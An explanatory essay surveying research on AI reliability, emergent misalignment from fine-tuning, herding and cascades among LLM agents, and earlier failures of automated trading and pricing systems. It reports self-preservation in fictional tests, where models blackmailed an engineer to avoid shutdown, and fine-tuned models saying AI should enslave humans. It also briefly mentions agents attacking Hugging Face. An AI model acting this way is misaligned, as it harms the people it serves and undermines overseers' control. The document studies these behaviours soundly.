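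The ratio is still useful to an overseer. Someone who has tested the smaller model knows that it answers about 10 too low and can add 10 to every answer. The larger model leaves almost nothing to correct, and earlier tests could not have revealed the few errors that remain. Averaging several attempts helps. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average over 30 attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

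Critics objected online that the study's conclusions went well beyond this. Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, as when an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The critics replied that a superhuman system with a variance of one in a thousand and a squared bias of one in a million would count as almost perfectly incoherent, although it would hardly ever make a mistake. A broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. Variance can also be a sign of skill, since a good poker player varies when to bluff so that opponents can't predict it.

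Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, accepted the point about the broken program but thought the superhuman example was good news. If such a system pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, the goal would probably vary between copies and from day to day, making a sustained plan against people less likely. Sohl-Dickstein made an exception for systems trained towards a badly chosen goal, because they could pursue it very consistently.

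The critics also argued that a wrong answer in a science test comes from lack of ability, not from the system's aims. This seems right about most of the tasks, and it limits what the study can show about misalignment. The safety questions come closer to testing aims, but they ask a model what it would do, and a system that wanted to hide its aims could answer them consistently and well. Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends measured in small models have often held for much larger ones, and that such measurements are a better guide to superhuman systems than thought experiments. The disagreement is largely about whether the mistakes of today's models resemble the failures that people fear from future ones. The study can't settle that, because it contains no examples of those failures.

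Critics also complained that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein responded that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. However, one of those two was the experiment with tiny models, and the other was a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, companies, AI models and famous humans by how intelligent or how coherent they seemed. Only the third used large language models, and its results were mixed. The revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than the earlier emphasis on larger models being less coherent.

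The result about reasoning length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. Models reason longer about harder questions, and on a hard question a model may be guessing, which would scatter its answers however long it reasoned. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question at the median length. They found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The question's difficulty can't explain that difference, because both halves answer the same question.

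One critic proposed another explanation. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a longer argument can be made for any of them. Longer answers would then vary more, whoever wrote them. The study also contains some evidence that length isn't the cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Plausibly, a model that reasons unusually long about a question has often become confused, and the length is a symptom. An overseer could still use it as a warning sign.

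*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives more direct evidence on consistency, because it scores how similar repeated runs are and does not divide by the error. Larger models were generally better at coping with changes in their circumstances, at avoiding harm, and at calibration (matching their stated confidence to how often they were right), but they were often less consistent from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. This would matter little if every order led to the same result, but the results were also only modestly consistent, and even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks.

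Better calibration partly makes up for this. If the answers a model gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, users can check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. The model may still be erratic, but users have a fairly good idea of when to expect errors.

### When training spreads further than intended, or not as far

After a model's main training, developers usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and they need to know how far the effects will spread. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a well-known surprise when they fine-tuned models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. The original GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, gave no misaligned answers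 on a chosen set of open questions, but after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of flawed code it gave them about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual result as highly surprising. The bad behaviour was also easy to miss. Someone who asked the model five such questions, once each, would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

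The apparent purpose of the examples mattered as well as their content. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on flawed code that the user had requested for teaching. A natural explanation is that a model which inserts flaws without warning learns something about what kind of assistant it is, whereas one that helps a teacher does not. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

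A model's earlier training can also change what it learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how the models should behave before fine-tuning them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because they had been trained on different documents. A developer who inspected only the fine-tuning examples could not have predicted the difference.

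The effects of training can spread in useful directions for similar reasons. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix this in older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. They trained a model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though the training had cast it as an adviser and not as the one under threat. They also tried training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the misbehaviour to less than a third of its earlier level, although the material had nothing to do with the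 test. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

Training on cases like the test therefore had a narrow effect, while training on code with security flaws also changed how the model behaved in conversations about quite different subjects. Developers can't yet reliably predict from the training examples how broad the effect will be, so they have to test the model in situations unlike those it was trained on.

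## Experiments on groups of AI agents

A developer can test one copy of a model thoroughly and still not know what a thousand copies will do when each can see what the others have chosen. Sociologists have the same difficulty with people. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people sampled 48 unfamiliar songs online and downloaded the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what anyone else had downloaded. Others joined one of the separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants there had downloaded each song. A song's success varied much more between these worlds than its appeal to independent listeners could explain.

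### Repeating the Music Lab with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that none could have been in the models' training data, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented persona with favourite genres. The agent picked four titles from the full list, read the lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song.

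The experiment used 17 worlds for each model. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about each other. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In the eight with weak influence, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order. In the eight with strong influence, the most recommended songs came first. In total, there were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

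They measured unpredictability by comparing worlds that began identically. If a song gets 10% of all recommendations in one world and 2% in another, the difference is 0.08. They averaged this difference over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds, and then over the 48 songs. The result is always small. Even if every world gave all its recommendations to a different song, it would be only 2/48, or about 0.042, because most songs would get no recommendations in any world. For the independent world, they repeatedly split the agents at random into two groups of 720 and compared the groups.

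When agents chose alone, unpredictability was close to zero for every model because the variation in individual choices averaged out. When agents could see the counts, unpredictability rose for all 13 models. Non-reasoning models were nearly twice as unpredictable as reasoning models, and more than twice as unpredictable as the people in the original experiment. For every model under strong influence, the recommendations of the first 30 agents in a world predicted songs' later popularity better than the songs' appeal in the independent world did.

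Herding can be predictable. If agents in every world had converged on the same song, an overseer could have forecast the winner after one trial. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also measured how far each world's recommendations had moved from those of the independent world. Under weak influence, they moved on average about nine times as far as people's choices had, and under strong influence, four times as far.

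People's choices also tended to drift back towards the better songs. The researchers split each world's history in half and checked whether popularity matched independent appeal more closely in the second half. Among people, it did in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. Hashemi and colleagues call these lasting departures from independent appeal "runaway cascades". This is a milder sense of "runaway" than engineers use, since it requires only that an early lead persist. They accept that the models might have corrected themselves in a longer experiment.

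More capable models were less susceptible to influence. The correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its unpredictability, relative to its own independent world, was about −0.7 under both kinds of influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. But there were only thirteen models, and the high scorers were mostly reasoning models, so it's hard to tell whether general ability or reasoning made the difference. Less herding also didn't guarantee self-correction.

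The comparison with people is rough because the human participants heard the songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded them instead of recommending them. They were also much more likely than the models to pick whatever was at the top of a list, which may have inflated human herding in the strong condition. The comparison between agents of the same model choosing with and without seeing the counts is much better controlled, and it is the one relevant to unpredictability.

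The agents' limited information also matters, because someone who must pick four songs from 48 unfamiliar titles has good reason to look at what others recommend. When the researchers let agents examine 12 songs instead of four, herding and unpredictability both fell, although the main patterns remained.

### Cascades that theory could forecast

A month later, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Baumann and Starnini built networks of 1,000 agents, all running mistral:7b, a small open model. A few randomly chosen agents began by sharing a short political post, such as "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." Each time more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the researchers told the agent how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had in total, then asked it to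 answer yes or no to sharing the post too. The cascade ended when no new agents shared the post in a round.

To forecast these cascades, they first measured how one agent responds. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of *m* sharing contacts out of *k*, for agents with up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries per post. Agents with more contacts needed more of them to share the post before sharing it themselves, but a smaller fraction. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared the post at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 out of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Many theories of how behaviour spreads assume that only the fraction matters, so they would predict the same response from both agents.

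The next step was to allow for repeated requests. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.2 when a second has, and 0.4 when a third has. The chance that it refuses all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43, so the chance that it has shared by then is 57%. In general, if f(m, k) is the chance of sharing on a single request, the chance of having shared by the time *m* contacts have is

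1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Baumann and Starnini fed these probabilities into a mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's actual neighbours with typical ones. They started with the fraction of agents that initially share, calculated how many of their neighbours would join them, and repeated the calculation until the fraction sharing stopped changing. A tipping point is a starting fraction at which the final fraction jumps.

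The theory predicted the average size of the cascades well, including their tipping points, without any further queries to the model. On a sparse network where agents had two contacts on average, for example, the post about guns jumped to about 73% of the agents once roughly 1.6% had started it, while the other three posts spread gradually. This is because an agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared a post, passed it on 82% of the time if it was the post about guns and at most 23% of the time if it was one of the others.

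Baumann and Starnini's forecasts were much worse when they kept the fraction of an agent's contacts who shared a post but averaged over the number of contacts. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, these forecasts were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points in the size of the cascade, depending on the post. Only 11% of the agents in that network had ten or more contacts, but their responses made up 94% of the average used in the forecasts.

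The full theory's success is less impressive than it sounds. The agents had no memory and hardly any persona, and they saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect a decision. Baumann and Starnini say they expected the agreement for this reason. They also tested only one model, one prompt and four posts. Their more useful finding may be that a sensible-looking measurement can easily lead to a bad forecast.

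### Predictable odds and unpredictable winners

An old puzzle about an urn helps to explain why these two studies are compatible. The urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour, so the more often a colour has come up, the more likely it is to come up again. After many draws the share of red balls settles, with equal probability, anywhere between 0% and 100%. The odds are known exactly, but nobody can predict from the start how a single run will turn out.

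The forecast improves after the early draws. If half the balls are red after 30 draws, the final share will typically be within about nine percentage points of a half. An overseer who can't predict a run in advance may therefore be able to predict it soon after it begins, though the forecast is useful only if there is time to act on it.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how much single runs differ, while Baumann and Starnini mainly forecast the average of many runs. The uncertainty Baumann and Starnini report still shows how much their single runs differ. Each point in their results averages 100 cascades, so the standard deviation of single cascades is ten times the standard error of the average. It is typically about one percentage point, so even a single cascade is easy to forecast. At its highest it is about 40 percentage points, because a cascade near a tipping point either takes off or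 dies out.

Unpredictability was therefore concentrated near the tipping points, as cascade theory would predict. An owner who knew where those points were could stay well away from them. That would have been harder in the music worlds, because every run began with all the songs tied and early accidents could always decide which ones led.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the odds of different collective outcomes. They adapted the Ising model, a physics model of magnets in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, to agents that revise their opinions under social pressure. The fitted model predicted the agents' behaviour on questions and kinds of network that the researchers had not used to fit it. Given the agents' initial opinions, it also approximately reproduced the spread of collective outcomes. Knowing the odds is less reassuring,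 though, when there is only one group and a bad outcome would be permanent.

### More agents, and different connections between them

Neither of the two main studies varied the number of agents, so they do not test whether larger groups are more surprising. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) varied the number in a simple game. Two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Nobody tells the agents to agree as a group, but most groups eventually settle on one word.

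Larger groups were more predictable. In one example with GPT-4o, the word that large groups favour won 63% of runs in the smallest group shown, and 72%, 98% and 100% in successively larger ones. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In small groups, a few chance matches early on could decide the outcome, but in large groups they cancelled out. This finding is the opposite of Yasseri's claim that unpredictability grows exponentially with the number of agents.

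Larger groups help cancel out accidents in the word game, but 720 agents were not enough to do so in the music worlds. A likely reason is the order in which the agents act. In the music worlds they chose one at a time, and each saw the combined results of everyone before it, so adding more agents later can't undo what the first 30 did. In the word game, a larger group has more pairs meeting before either word has gained a lead.

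The result became more certain, but it was no easier to infer from tests on one agent. Given one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. For two other pairs, large Llama groups did not settle on either word. A developer who tested only individual agents or small groups could have been confident but wrong about large groups. Flint and colleagues therefore warn that some risks may appear only at particular group sizes.

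Evidence about how group size affects conformity is mixed. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own leanings counted for less. But Baumann and Starnini cite earlier experiments in which agents followed a majority less strongly in larger groups, and say their own results agree.

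How agents are connected seems to affect how fast a group agrees more often than what it agrees on. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran the word game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents. They compared 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, and in 40 of them the same word won most runs however the agents were connected. The sparsest networks took up to 12 times as long to agree.

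GPT-4o agents choosing between "tall" and "short" settled on "tall" at least 99.5% of the time when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed partners, they settled on "short" at least 94.5% of the time. The outcome was highly predictable in each setup, but a forecast based on one setup would almost always be wrong for the other.

Passaro and colleagues also planted agents that kept repeating the losing word. On the network with the most prominent hubs, these agents typically had to make up 16% of the group to overturn the established word if they were placed at random, 3% if they occupied the hubs, and 35% if they occupied the least connected positions. In a group of 10,000, 300 agents at the hubs could therefore have the same effect as 1,600 placed at random, so someone who knew only the number of hostile agents could not tell whether the group was safe.

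*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found that when agents discussed whether claims were true, which agents were connected explained almost none of the final result. The study recorded 73,080 exchanges in which one of eight small models heard another agent's view and revised its confidence, then used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. Some models became more confident than either agent had been, rather than just moving towards the other agent's view, and this effect built up over successive rounds. If average confidence in a false claim starts at 20% and rises by half a percentage point per round, it reaches 100% after 160 rounds, regardless of which agents talk to each other.

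For four of the eight models Dhayalkar tested, groups of agents ended up confident in false claims. Anyone who had measured the drift could have predicted this outcome, but it was still bad. The models all had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the drift may not be typical of larger ones. More encouragingly, El and colleagues found that agents with the right answer to a factual question had more influence than those with a wrong one, and that discussion made their groups more accurate.

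### Errors passed from agent to agent

Agents that work together use each other's output, so a mistake could grow each time an agent builds on it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested this with 500 short chains of two or three agents, in which each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. They split the answers into factual claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

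In chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Each handover multiplied the score by about 0.8, so unsupported claims tended to die out. Factual accuracy, measured separately, slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed some correct detail along with the dubious statements. These results do not support the idea that errors inevitably grow as agents pass work along. However, the chains covered familiar subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, on which a later agent could often recognise a mistake from its own knowledge.

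*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, including financial analysis, fixing software, and planning in the game Minecraft. It tested 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, and gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets. It reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for teams whose members worked separately, 7.8 for teams that debated, 4.4 for teams with a coordinator who checked the work, and 5.1 for teams that combined a coordinator with direct contact between members.

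The 17-fold amplification figure estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that a badly organised team makes 17 times as many mistakes. When Kim and colleagues counted finished tasks, the separate workers succeeded 37% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the team failed about 1.2 times as often. Once they allowed for other features of the teams, the amplification figure did not significantly predict performance. The separate workers never communicated, so they could not have passed mistakes to each other. Their mistakes reached the final answer because nobody checked them.

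The kind of task mattered much more. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which is easy to divide up. Teams of separate workers did 70% worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. Kim and colleagues' statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases not used to build it, but it was worse at predicting how well an arrangement would do, explaining only about 37% of the variation in performance.

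These teams had at most four agents. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. They recorded more than 1.5 million steps and grouped them into cascades, each containing all the work that could be traced to one agent's initial claim. A cascade includes delegated tasks, revisions and objections, so a large one isn't necessarily a failure.

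Cascade sizes were heavy-tailed, meaning that very large cascades were rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Venkatesh and Cui's estimates imply that cascades of at least 50 steps are about 17 times as common as cascades of at least 500. This pattern holds until limits on memory and computing budgets cut the largest cascades short.

The largest cascade grew roughly in proportion to N<sup>0.85</sup>, where N is the number of agents, so doubling the group made it about 1.8 times as large. Much of this growth is expected from a bigger sample, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. The shape of the distribution of cascade sizes hardly changed beyond about 64 agents, and extreme value theory predicts growth of about N<sup>0.82</sup> from that shape alone. A company that tested eight agents would never have seen the largest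 cascades that 512 can produce, but it could have estimated their size from tests on 64.

Agents in larger groups also combined separate lines of work less often. The rate fell from 0.21 in short cascades in small groups to 0.07 in the largest cascades among 512 agents. Success was highest at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most intensely active runs failed. Hard tasks might cause both intense activity and failure, so this correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other. But when Venkatesh and Cui prompted the agents to combine their work whenever they had been starting new lines of work faster than they merged them, success improved, especially where the imbalance had been worst. This suggests that poor integration was at least part of the cause of failure.

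### What the experiments leave out

In the experiments with songs, posts and words, each agent only makes a few small choices. It has no tools, so it can't check a claim, spend money or delete a file. It has no long task to finish and loses nothing if the group goes wrong. Kim and colleagues, and Venkatesh and Cui, gave their agents tools and tasks with many steps, but these were benchmark tasks, where failure only lowers a score. Most groups also consisted of copies of a single model, whereas agents from different companies will meet on the open internet.

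These omissions can make the experiments too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. An agent with tools could read all 48 lyrics and ignore the recommendations, or look up a false claim before repeating it. But tools also let agents do irreversible damage. Agents that can send messages, unlike those that only answer yes or no about a post, may also persuade each other or make plans together, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

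Memory may be the hardest omission to fix. In the word game, each of two agents says one of two words, so each remembered meeting has four possible results. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 histories, few enough for Flint and colleagues to measure the model's response to every one. With ten meetings there would be about 1.4 million histories, and with 20 more than a trillion. A working agent may remember thousands of messages and commands, so anyone forecasting how a group of such agents will behave has to guess which parts of their histories matter.

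## What fast automated systems did before language models

Programs far simpler than language models have traded shares, set prices and edited websites for decades, often reacting to one another faster than anyone could follow. They have little memory and cannot plan together, so they are a poor guide to what capable agents might do on purpose. But their failures happened in the real world, often with money at stake, and left detailed records.

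### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and fewer people than usual were offering to buy. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

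The company used a program that tried to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon fast trading firms were passing many of the same contracts back and forth, which became known as "hot potato" trading. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders then doubled the volume by reselling to each other, the program would try to sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had appeared.

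The program's own sales also fed this loop. If each contract it sold changed hands n times within a minute, the sale added n to the volume and led the program to sell another 0.09n contracts. The loop's gain was therefore 0.09n, which exceeds 1 only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times. Many other people were trading too, so n was probably lower than that. In that case, this loop sped up the selling but would not have run away by itself.

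As prices fell, some traders bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45 the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange company CME Group, told the US Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second.

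That drop set off an automatic safeguard, which paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. According to CME Group, the market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling. Small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level, and there were now almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below the share's 2:40 price. By 3:08 most prices had returned to sensible levels.

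### What caused the crash

The crash did not require any of the fast traders' programs to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified 16 that traded constantly but held few contracts for long. These accounts made up 29% of trading on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, and shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 they had just bought. Yet the statistical relationship between their trading and price changes was much the same during the fall as on the previous days. So knowing how these programs behaved on ordinary days would not have been enough to predict the crash.

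The role of the large sale is more disputed. The data company Nanex argued that a flood of price quotes and delays in data feeds started the crash, and that most of the fund company's sales came after the market had begun to recover. The regulators' figures partly support Nanex on timing, since the program had sold less than half of its contracts when the price reached its lowest point and sold the rest while prices were rising. The sale may have started the fall, but its size alone can't explain why the price fell so far.

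In 2015 the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Eric Aldrich, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and two colleagues accepted that Sarao had done this but thought the crash could have happened anyway. They blamed unsettled markets and the large sale, and thought that delays of up to 90 seconds in reporting trades might have contributed (UC Santa Cruz, 2016).

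In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasise that connections between markets failed. Normally, if something is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second, which brings the prices back together. They write in INSEAD Knowledge that this trading broke down shortly before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to collapse. On this view, the seller was in trouble because it could reach only the buyers in one market, and more connection between markets would have helped.

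Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, offer some of the most direct evidence about speed. They compared five crashes with a formula that predicts how far prices should fall when somebody sells a given amount. In 2010 prices temporarily fell further than predicted, which suggests that selling quickly makes the fall worse. In 1929, when people sold more slowly, prices fell less than predicted. But Kyle and Obizhaeva also think that the markets of 1929 were more resilient because they were less integrated, which fits poorly with Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation. Five crashes are too few to separate the effects of speed from those of integration.

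### Price jumps too fast for people

Much smaller crashes happen too quickly for anyone to notice. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a jump when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 jumps, or more than ten per trading day.

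Events that lasted longer than about a second followed a power law, a pattern in which larger price moves are rarer by a regular proportion. Financial price changes over longer periods often follow one too. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included events shorter than about 950 milliseconds for upward jumps and 650 milliseconds for crashes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this threshold the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which people can no longer influence prices.

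Their explanation is that very fast programs crowd into the same strategies. In their model, each trader looks at whether the last m price changes were up or down, which allows about 2<sup>m+1</sup> meaningfully different strategies. A trader with time to consider ten past changes has 2,048 strategies to choose from, so 1,000 traders will rarely act alike. A program that must act within milliseconds might look at only three changes, which leaves 16 strategies and an average of more than 60 traders using each. Large groups then buy or sell together by accident. With crowding, the typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders, so quadrupling the traders quadruples the swing. Without crowding, the swing grows with the square root of that number, so quadrupling the traders only doubles it.

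*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) proposes a simpler explanation. American rules normally stop an exchange from filling an order if another exchange is advertising a better price. A trader in a hurry can get round this with an "intermarket sweep order", which tells one exchange to fill the order at once. The trader must also send orders to match the best price on every other exchange. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, not the orders waiting behind it, so a large sweep order can use up worse and worse offers on one exchange while better ones go unused elsewhere.

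Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of these events from four especially volatile months and attributed 68% of them to sweep orders. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs's share price fell by 1.6% in less than 0.4 seconds and immediately rebounded. Of the 58 trades in that fall, 57 were part of sweep orders, so a single impatient seller could have caused it without any chain reaction between programs.

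Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a rule about crashes could explain the sudden price jumps, because upward jumps were about as common as downward ones. But sweep orders can push prices in either direction, so that argument doesn't rule them out. However, the labels on the trades don't identify who sent the orders, so several programs might have been reacting to each other by sending sweep orders. Also, 28% of the events fitted neither of the two types that Golub and colleagues defined. The jumps are real, but they are weak evidence that machines interacting at high speed produce a new kind of unpredictable behaviour.

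In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared such price jumps across several years. They found that liquidity, roughly how easily people can trade without moving the price, was the main factor in the jumps, and that prices recovered in similar ways in different years. This fits what happened in 2010, when a modest sale met almost no orders to buy.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

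The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its fast automated order router malfunctioned. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician updating the router failed to copy the new code to one of its servers, and nobody checked, so that server still held old code. Knight had moved the function that signaled to the old code when an order was complete, and had never tested whether the old code still worked after the move.

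On 1 August the server received orders that activated the old code, and it began sending small orders continuously. The SEC found that Knight's router had been handling 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades per second. According to Courthouse News, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

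The old code and the new orders interacted in a way Knight had not expected, a small example of the complex interaction Perrow described. But the failure did not depend on other firms' programs responding, and it was not self-reinforcing. The unwanted trades accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so stopping the router after five minutes instead of 45 might have prevented almost nine-tenths of them. A limit on the total value of the firm's trades could have stopped the router automatically.

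Knight also had a chance to prevent the accident. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. The SEC noted that Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and Knight did not act on them that day. Speed made this ordinary mistake expensive without making it hard to foresee.

### The $23 million book about flies

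In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking very high prices for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 genetics book. Used copies cost as little as $35.54. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) reports that the new copies first cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, and that both prices rose every day.

Eisen worked out that the sellers were using simple programs. One seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other, bordeebook, charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. A seller might charge more than a competitor if it doesn't own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order.

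Each time both programs updated, the prices went up by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684.

Given Eisen's first figures, profnath would raise its price to 0.9983 × $2,198,177.95, or about $2,194,441. Bordeebook would then raise its own to 1.270589 times that, or about $2,788,233. After ten rounds, the calculated price is within $100 of $23,698,655.93, the highest Eisen saw. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, so the programs updated them about once a day.

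This was a runaway process, with a gain of about 1.27, but it was slow and simple. The price doubled roughly every three days. If the spiral had started at $35.54, it would have taken about 46 days to reach the prices that Eisen first saw, and a seller who looked at the listing once a week would have noticed long before then. Predicting the spiral required knowing both pricing rules, but anyone who knew them could have predicted it almost to the dollar. It would not have happened if profnath had undercut its rival by more than 21%, because the gain would then have been below 1.

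The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the spiral ended when profnath noticed it and stepped in.

### Wikipedia's bots

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) tracked how often Wikipedia's editing bots undid each other's changes between 2001 and 2010. The researchers described these reversals as sterile "fights", although all the bots were meant to help the encyclopedia. Yasseri, who worked on the study, drew on it for the claim that unpredictability grows exponentially.

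Geiger and Halfaker re-examined the same kind of interactions in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and reached a different conclusion. They counted how often one bot undid another's edit, but also looked at what the bots were doing and why, and found that the overwhelming majority of the supposed fights were routine, productive work.

A bot may have good reason to reverse another bot's edit. For example, one bot might add a notice that an article is locked, and another might remove the notice when the lock expires. If the article is locked several times over the years, these edits look like a long-running conflict in the data. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* points out that many of the bots' regular tasks require them to undo each other's edits.

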